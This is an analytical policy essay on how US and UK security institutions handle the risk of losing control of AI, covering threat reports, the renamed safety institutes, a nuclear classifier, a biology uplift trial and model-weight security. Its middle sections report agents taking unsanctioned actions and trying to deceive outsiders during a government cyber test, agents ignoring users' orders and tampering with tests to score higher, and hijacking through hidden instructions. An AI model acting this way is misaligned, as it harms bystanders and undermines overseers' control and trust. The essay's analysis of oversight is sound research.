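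Greg Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Joel Meyer, who had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, called the risk of extinction "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024). He did list humans losing control of advanced systems among the future dangers, but objected that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage. By then he worked for a company that sells AI software, and he wanted agencies to adopt the technology faster. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw both hype and real threats, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

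Many safety advocates were pleased. *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the report as detailed and concrete. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the report but thought it would not persuade an informed skeptic. Its claim that companies lacked safeguards against loss of control rested on alarming remarks from about three people, who might have been the most worried of the 200 interviewed. He wanted to know what share of interviewees thought their company was unprepared. He also thought the report understated the danger because it considered only loss of control through failed alignment, and not the possibility that competition would lead people to hand control to AI systems by choice.

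Congress has not created the licensing agency, and no federal law forbids large training runs. Washington did tighten controls on AI chips, but that policy predates Gladstone's report. The report is therefore poor evidence that access to government brings influence over policy. It may have affected what officials know, but the only testimony comes from a company whose business is briefing them. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that policymakers had consistently taken the issue seriously before ChatGPT, and that the debate became polarized afterwards as technology companies lobbied for light regulation. Beall left to start a political action committee on AI safety, which suggests he thought elections might achieve what a report had not. The brothers studied security at AI companies in 2025 and arms control in 2026.

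### Other assessments

The National Security Commission on AI came closest to addressing loss of control in a passage on more general AI in its 2021 report, which advised the government to monitor progress and ensure that such systems stayed aligned with human goals and values. President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI went further. It defined AI safety to include accidents and unintended behavior as well as malicious use, and ordered tests of whether frontier models could act maliciously on their own or help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

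US intelligence agencies have been slower to address loss of control. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three of their annual threat assessments. The 2024 edition linked AI to new chemical weapons and to surveillance by authoritarian governments. The 2025 edition linked it to Russian anti-drone systems and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. The 2026 edition gives AI much more space, mostly as something that strengthens existing rivals. It also warns that people must engineer autonomous systems carefully before deploying them widely in war. In Defense One's account, this concern about malfunctioning weapons is the closest the three editions come to misalignment.

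Government-commissioned assessments may not rank dangers neutrally. Intelligence officials talked at length about AI and election interference in 2024 but rarely mentioned it by 2026, although foreign governments were still using AI to spread disinformation. In between, the Trump administration had dismantled federal efforts against disinformation. An administration that wants to deploy AI quickly may have just as little interest in hearing about loss of control.

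In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan for advanced AI. Section 1535 of that year's defense authorization act required an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, and a report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). An earlier bill by Senator Mike Rounds, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), had named it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. According to Lawfare, the committee's duties are to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress, analyze threats and write policies to reduce risk. Two neighboring sections may matter more for misalignment, because officials could use them to catch a model that behaves badly without an adversary's involvement. They order common standards for testing the AI models the Pentagon buys and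 isolated computing environments for experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

In a 2025 RAND study of emergency preparedness, Elika Somani and colleagues treat loss of control as a possible disaster that governments need to plan for, much as they plan for epidemics.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 provides a civilian comparison. An international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote it, with advice from representatives of about 30 countries.

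| Document | Does loss of control appear? | Definition | Stated likelihood | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Indirectly, in a passage on more general AI | None | None | Monitor progress; keep systems aligned with human goals and values |
| Harris and colleagues (2024) | Yes, as one of two main risks | A system so capable that it escapes all efforts to contain its impact | Uncertain; the 4–20% estimates cover all AI incidents | Licensing, limits on computing power, alignment research, an international agency |
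| National Security Memorandum (2024) | In part, as malicious action by a model on its own | No separate definition | None | Test frontier models before and after release |
| Intelligence threat assessments (2024–2026) | Not by name in Defense One's account; a warning about autonomy in war in 2026 | None | None | Careful engineering before wide deployment |
| Somani and colleagues, RAND (2025) | Yes, as the main subject | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose system | No figure | Plans to detect, report and contain incidents |
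| Defense act, section 1535 (2025) | Not by name in published summaries | None | None | Forecasts, study of rivals, policies to reduce risk |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Yes, among malfunctions | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | Experts disagree widely | None, by design |

### Absent, secondary or recast

Loss of control is a secondary concern in most of these documents. The same is true of two works by Washington policy groups. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) mentions it after automated cyberattacks and biosecurity, and the Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists it after weapons of mass destruction and destabilizing military uses. Loss of control gets at least equal treatment in Gladstone's report and RAND's study of emergency preparedness, where it was an intended subject. It is nearly absent from the documents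 on which enemies the country should worry about.

The intelligence assessments come closest to recasting loss of control as something an enemy does, while other reports change the subject more subtly. One example is *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025 by RAND and Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. AI researchers use "the control problem" to mean the task of keeping a powerful system under human direction, but the section of the introduction called "The Problem of Control" is about deterring governments from attacking one another's AI programs. The editors had asked about competition between states, and one contributor, Miles Brundage, did warn that racing companies could cut corners and cause a catastrophic accident. The subject changed even though the project's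 funders included Open Philanthropy, a donor to AI safety work. The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) says that autonomy makes AI agents "hard to control", but presents this as a problem because it delays their adoption by companies and government agencies.

The evidence only partly supports the critics' claim that the partnership pushes misalignment aside. Before the State Department hired Gladstone, the officials the brothers met thought AI risk was somebody else's job, so there was little work on misalignment to displace. The contract then paid for an unusually full discussion of misalignment. The civilian report does not rank loss of control first either, and its experts disagreed about how likely that outcome is. Weak evidence and expert disagreement are therefore part of the reason loss of control ranks low in the security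 documents. The civilian report does have the advantage of a category for malfunctions, which covers risks that do not depend on an enemy.

None of the US documents in the table gives a probability of loss of control. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, has given one since leaving. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He was speaking for himself, and other experts would give much lower figures. But intelligence agencies routinely estimate the likelihood of a foreign attack from thin evidence and state their confidence in the estimate, and they could do the same for loss of control. The Pentagon committee's report, due in January 2027, will be an early test of whether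 a security institution will estimate that risk separately from its rivals' progress.

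## The AI safety institutes and weapons testing

When officials told the Harris brothers that AI risk was another department's responsibility, no department was yet responsible for it. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the name. Outsiders can test the claim that security framing draws attention away from misalignment by comparing what the institutes published before and after the change.

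### Two changes of name

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, but it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasts this with the aim the government gave the institute in 2023, which was to explore all the risks of AI, from bias to humanity losing control of it.

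Every danger on the new list has a human perpetrator. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle sent Parliament a written statement, which the House of Lords published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In it he cited Yoshua Bengio's expert panel on the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. The government had openly dropped the work on bias but kept misalignment as a less prominent concern.

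The American change went further. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", track competition with other countries, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American products.

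Lutnick also assigned the center to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' AI systems. This reflected adversary-centered reasoning, since an American model that deceived its users could do the same damage. Elsewhere he mentioned threats in domestic systems, so the center had room to study such a model, but nobody had told it to.

### How joint weapons testing works

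A chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous only if it is correct, and most employees of an AI company cannot tell whether it is. Much of the correct information is "restricted data", a category of secrets that Congress created in 1946. A physicist with a clearance can judge the answer but cannot simply mark the company's transcripts, because confirming that an answer is correct would reveal the secret. Biology has a milder version of this problem. Most of the research is public, so a good virologist can check a laboratory procedure. Judging whether the answer would help someone turn a culture into a weapon is harder without knowledge of past weapons programs and current threat assessments, and governments classify part of that knowledge.

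Anthropic has described how it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, to get around the problem. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous answers out of it as a hostile user would. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish talk about building a weapon from talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign.

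Neither side could give the other the data needed to check the classifier, because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*) from examples that the NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA compared the results with the correct labels, and the two repeated the process.

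In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them almost half the time. In real use, the false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate. If, for illustration, one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were about building a weapon and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then in a million conversations it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

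Anthropic ran into this problem when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some who only wanted to discuss the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition and used it on only a percentage of Claude's traffic. It caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

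The classifier is a fair example of what access can bring, because Anthropic could not have obtained the NNSA's list without the agency's help. But the partnership that was trying to keep weapons knowledge from the public was also preparing Claude for use inside the government. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, and that the classifier built on that work.

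Other companies' models are tested under a wider arrangement. The U.S. Department of Energy (2024), which has 17 national laboratories, made an agreement on AI testing with the Commerce Department in the summer of 2024. That November the US institute set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members as the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, Homeland Security, and the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA). The institute has the agreements with companies, and the agencies lend it specialists and equipment for joint tests on subjects from radiological material to conventional weapons. By May 2026 the task force had participants from more than ten agencies, and the NSA's part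 in testing cyber capabilities grew that year. The American turn toward security came before Lutnick renamed the institute, since the Biden administration had created the task force seven months earlier.

Companies take part in testing by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the center a version with weaker safeguards or none, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

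### How strong the biological evidence is

Red teaming measures what a model knows, but a beginner with a knowledgeable chatbot may still fail at the laboratory bench. The largest published experiment on this question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026), which recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers switched on, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI.

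Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

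Other results favored AI somewhat. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models did worst at molecular cloning, where they often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

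This is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months, but weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems specialized in biology make fewer mistakes with sequences, and that people are getting better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also tested only beginners, whereas the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was an expert, and an expert can tell when a model's answer is wrong. But the trial may have been easier than a real attack, since an attacker would also have to find the laboratory and the materials.

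Lutnick wanted the center to work on "demonstrable" risks, but the best public experiment on biology showed a small and uncertain effect. Agencies may have stronger results that they cannot publish. Even so, officials cannot justify putting biological misuse ahead of misalignment by calling the public evidence for misuse solid and the evidence for misalignment speculative.

### What the institutes published before and after

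The table gives examples of each institute's work. They are not a full count of publications.

| | Misuse and foreign rivals | The models' own conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, before February 2025 | Joint tests with the US institute on biology and cyber skills | Plans for safety cases about loss of control |
| Britain, after | Criminal misuse team, cyber tests | Alignment grants, report on unsanctioned actions by agents |
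| United States, before June 2025 | Weapons testing task force, tests of agent hijacking | Joint tests of skill at software and AI development |
| United States, after | Reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek, hijacking tests comparing US and Chinese models | Research on agents that cheat in tests |

Even under their old names, both institutes spent much of their effort on misuse. Their joint tests of new models in late 2024 measured what the models could do, not whether they would follow instructions when nobody was checking. The British institute had planned safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, but most of its alignment funding came later.

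UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, on July 30, 2025, five months after the renaming (it is listed among the publications in *We are now the AI Security Institute*). The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told DIGIT that alignment was "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, so an administration that wanted dominance in AI was also willing to endorse alignment research. The fund grew, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

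About a fifth of the money, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also backers. The funding may not continue. In February 2026 Capacity reported that a second round would follow later that year, but by August the project was telling applicants on its website that a similar program was unlikely in 2026. The institute said it would offer other academic grants.

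UK AISI's most important finding about models' own conduct came from a test for misuse. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber exercise that staff ran 122 times on several models, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by a single Anthropic model. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive people who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the institute concluded that it did so to complete its task. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm.

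The institute cautioned that some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to think the task could not be solved within the rules, and that investigators could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. Still, this was misalignment in the ordinary sense, and people who work on security found it, stopped it within an hour and published it. The institute concluded that harm may come not only from deliberate misuse but also when capable agents "take unintended action beyond their authorised scope".

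The episode also counts against the institute. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited the decision, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. A security mandate is not needed to explain the mistake, since OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ many alignment researchers, reported incidents of their own that summer. Still, a team that thinks mainly about dangerous users might well overlook a dangerous agent. The episode also shows that some AI tests resemble the biodefense research described earlier more closely than a quiz about pathogens does, because the test itself put outsiders at risk.

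Another study connected with the institute collected nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI agents acted against their users' orders. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a fivefold rise in such reports over the period, though this could be partly because more people were using agents.

The American center published much less research of this kind. The main exception was its work on agents that cheat in evaluations to get higher scores, as the coding model did when it tampered with its tests. In a briefing that March (NIST, 2026), the center listed five areas of work: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking the competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Much of its published testing concerned agent hijacking, in which an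 attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read. The center began this testing in January 2025, under its old name, and later used it to show that Chinese models were easier to hijack. It also asked the public how to limit and monitor what agents can access.

The center's publications may not represent its work well. Most of the 40 evaluations are not public, and the center shares results with companies in confidence and passes findings to national security agencies. It also kept staff who worried about misalignment, including Paul Christiano, its head of safety until 2026. Critics cannot tell whether the unpublished evaluations include tests for deception, so the center may be doing more than they can see.

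The institute that put "security" in its name expanded its work on misalignment, while the center that narrowed its public work does not have the word in its name and took innovation and competition with China as its new priorities. The two cases therefore do not support a simple rule about security framing. Carvao (2025), writing a month after Lutnick's announcement, interpreted the American renaming as a move away from long-term risk toward speed and competitiveness. The center's priorities fit that interpretation better than they fit a takeover by defense officials.

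### Critics of the new names

On the day of Kyle's announcement, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, warned that the British institute would now cover only harms with a clear perpetrator. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares this to "ignoring the safety of an airplane and only worrying about who the pilot is". The group did not object to the word "security" and asked only that the US institute keep working on harms both with and without a clear perpetrator. Its reading of the announcement was reasonable, but the Alignment Project and the incident report have since provided evidence against it in Britain. The group's worry applies better to the American center.

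Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, make a different complaint, siding with safety engineers rather than alignment researchers. In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then have to show that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced this approach with "safety revisionism". They keep terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" but drop the risk limit that gave them meaning, and they use talk of an arms race and extinction to justify rushing unreliable models into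 military use.

Anthropic's nuclear classifier illustrates what Khlaaf and Myers West are asking for. Engineers grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed. The strictest of the four grades allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the loosest allows up to one in ten. The classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, about one in 19, which would put it in the loosest grade. Anthropic would answer that the classifier is one of several safeguards, but nobody has stated what failure rate is acceptable for all of them combined, or who should set it.

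Khlaaf and Myers West's case is weaker on the institutes' testing. They count the British institute among the bodies that use capability evaluations in place of proper assurance. But the company sells its model to everyone, and assuring one system for one use does not establish whether the model helps strangers make weapons. They also regard alignment as speculative, so critics who think the institutes neglect it cannot cite them in support. The view that alignment is speculative has become harder to hold since agents in a government test tried to deceive real people, although one incident under unusual conditions does not provide the failure rates their method requires.

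In a statement on the British renaming, Khlaaf also warned that "under the banner of security" officials might give AI systems superficial scrutiny and clear them for defense use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. In the press release that introduced the new name, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute depends on companies to switch off their filters for testing, and some of those companies also fund its alignment grants. But in August 2026 it published an unflattering account of Anthropic's model, which is some evidence that it can still criticize a partner.

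### Whether the label protected the work

Defenders answer that a government hostile to "safety" would otherwise have closed the institutes or cut them off from the companies. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the American change on these grounds, saying in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the new name means the core mission continues, with support from both parties and from industry. The defenders' argument is plausible because Trump had revoked Biden's order regulating AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The center survived, and a year later it had more companies under agreement and was testing models before release.

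The companies' agreements involved a compromise, since NIST renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. Nobody has published evidence that the administration had decided to close the institute and relented because of the label, so the argument that the label saved it rests on timing. That argument also does not explain why the center had to give misalignment so little public attention when the White House's plan had called for research on it.

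There is less evidence that Britain's institute needed saving. Kyle spoke days after Vance and may have wanted to please Washington, but his government did not oppose the institute's existence. By 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Its ties to defense and policing probably made this easier to justify to the Treasury. The alignment grants needed outside money, which suggests that work on weapons and crime was easier to fund.

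## Protecting AI companies from theft

AI safety advocates and the national security community both want to prevent the theft of model weights. Working on this problem largely spares them the choice the testing institutes faced, of how to divide their effort between deliberate harms and unintended ones. The acknowledgments in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a widely cited study of the problem, include the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving alongside Anne Neuberger, a White House cyber official, and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA.

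### What a thief would get

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. A thief who copies the finished weights avoids that expense. RAND estimated that running a model like these costs less than a cent per thousand words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

A thief who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring. Someone who stole Claude, for instance, would have no reason to run Anthropic's nuclear classifier alongside it. Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

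Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because the files are so large. Stealing a two-terabyte model over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes. If the company capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the theft would take about 23 days, and the company might notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether companies could impose such caps without harming legitimate work.

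Ideas are much harder to guard. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a training method. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that researchers told them a single insight might let a rival train models ten times more efficiently.

Competitors can also copy a model through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited the committee's earlier finding that DeepSeek had very probably copied OpenAI's models this way, and said such attacks had become more common and more sophisticated. Data center security doesn't prevent distillation, because the copier can collect answers as a customer. Limiting each account's use of the model helps,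 though a determined copier can open more accounts.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, planting a spy among job applicants, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and an armed break-in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The methods are largely independent, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

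The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor logins, records of access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
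| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Software that makes weights hard to copy, an insider threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

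Suppose a researcher at a company on level 3 wants to experiment with a new model. A colleague approves her request, and she uses the model through software, without getting access to the file itself. Monitors look for unusual activity. But the machines are still on a network, and a foreign agency that knows of a software flaw the developers haven't found might get through.

At level 5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies that serve customers. Guards inspect devices, and someone supervises everyone who enters. The company buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own. Engineers may not connect an outside laptop to repair a critical system, even if the repair takes longer without it. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from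 the national security community.

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the two highest. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical. Levels 4 and 5 are therefore informed estimates, although they rest on more expertise than most companies have.

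### How secure the companies are

AI companies rarely say in public which security level they have reached. In its follow-up, RAND says only that the measures at lower levels match practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". Specialists were still writing the requirements for the highest level in May 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared.

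According to the Harris brothers' April 2025 report, an expert who worked with the leading companies told them that the next generation of models could already require level 4 security, which would take at least a year and a half to two years and a "massive investment" to reach. On that estimate, a company that started immediately would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. Level 5 would almost certainly require new data centers.

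It is harder to establish how much has been stolen. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. RAND cites leading models from Meta and Mistral that leaked online, but neither leak is known to have been the work of a state. The Harris brothers make a much stronger claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They say insiders told them that states were regularly stealing weights. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company went months without repairing two flaws that together would have let someone steal its most valuable weights unnoticed.

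These accounts are specific, but the sources are anonymous, and the brothers' company makes its money from AI security work. Later warnings are not always independent. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) that called for military-grade security at AI companies used the brothers' report as part of its evidence. But many of the people from national security whom RAND interviewed said that the public never hears about most of the advanced attacks by states. The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak reassurance.

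Another former OpenAI researcher guessed that companies might tolerate weak defenses because executives expected only a mild punishment for poor security but feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it. Part of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people outside the company, which is a conventional reason for government to get involved.

### What government has offered

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to work with companies against "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others", as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* reports. The plan also called for more sharing of information, cyber risk evaluations and guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It proposed high-security data centers, but for military and intelligence use. The passages on theft offer companies collaboration but set no required level of protection.

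LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, welcomed the plan's attention to security at the companies and cited Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of "Situational Awareness", he had complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups". His argument may have influenced the plan, but the administration had other reasons to adopt it. David Feith, a China hawk and former Trump administration official, asked the House Intelligence Committee to imagine a crisis over Taiwan in which China was using a model stolen from an American company. Because China hawks and safety advocates both wanted better security, it is hard to show that the advocates' access was decisive.

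Gladstone AI's 2025 report asks for much more. The brothers spent a year interviewing over 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces soldiers. One soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable the roughly $2 billion facility, and its security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. Cheap changes to the building would block the simplest versions of the attack. The report urges the NSA to work directly with every leading company and asks agencies to send them regular warnings about threats, whether or not the government sets up a centralized project. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* notes that the brothers said the unredacted version had circulated in the White House, though this doesn't show that officials followed its advice.

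### Why safety advocates want it

Advocates also worry that theft would erase the time they hope to use for safety work. If Chinese developers are ten months behind and one of them steals the leader's newest weights, most of that gap disappears immediately. The brothers conclude that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." This is slightly overstated, because a thief still needs chips to run the model for many users. Export controls and weight security therefore reinforce each other.

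Theft could also undermine an agreement between governments. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training models above a certain size and let inspectors watch the large data centers. Inspectors looking for training runs would miss a stolen model, because it has already been trained. Each government would have to wonder whether the other already had a copy of its best system. Better security would remove one of the easiest ways to cheat.

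The Harris brothers see little prospect of an agreement that relies on trust. They want chips that can prove how their owners are using them, which they say are years away.

### Security for a company that races

Security protects a company's lead however the company uses the extra time. The brothers argue that without strong security, faster American progress would help China at least as much as the United States. If they are right, weak security gives an American company a reason to slow down, and good security removes that reason. They propose delaying China, securing the companies and then continuing toward superintelligence, with a way to halt if the technology looks too hard to control. The Action Plan offers companies help against theft without any such condition.

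Defenders can reply that strict security itself slows a company down. Isolated networks, supervised access and fewer people with permission all make research less efficient, and RAND expected levels 4 and 5 to require real sacrifices in productivity. This may be the only kind of slowdown that China hawks would accept. But the brothers also want the government to help pay for tools that make security less inconvenient, and the better those tools work, the less security would slow companies down.

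They also write that ordinary security alone cannot protect a national project, and that the government would have to run offensive operations against rivals' programs from the beginning. None of the measures at RAND's five levels involves attacking anyone, so guarding weights does not itself require such operations. They become part of the plan when officials try to preserve the companies' lead by weakening China. Beijing could then reasonably see the guarded data centers as part of a campaign against it.

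### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The brothers advise continuously monitoring staff and their communications and having employees hand over personal phones and laptops for review. They favor remote sites partly because local records and freedom of information requests might otherwise reveal sensitive details. A system that records every contact with outsiders will catch employees who tell a Senate committee that a safety test failed, as well as those who meet Chinese intelligence officers.

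Companies already have reasons to discourage both. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote a memo criticizing its security. A former researcher told the brothers that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. The brothers also heard dozens of complaints, from officials as well as researchers, that company policy teams filtered what Washington learned. They propose legal protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report problems, and direct contact between government overseers and researchers. These measures would help an employee who took a concern to the right official, but they would do little for outside scientists or the public if that official also wanted the project to move fast. In 1945, an official channel held up a petition from the atomic scientists.

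Personnel screening that treats family ties as a warning sign would also place many honest people under suspicion, including some who work on safety. A senior researcher at one leading company estimated that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The brothers want to clear more foreign researchers and clear them faster, but they also say that Chinese intelligence puts pressure on some American citizens of Chinese origin through their relatives.

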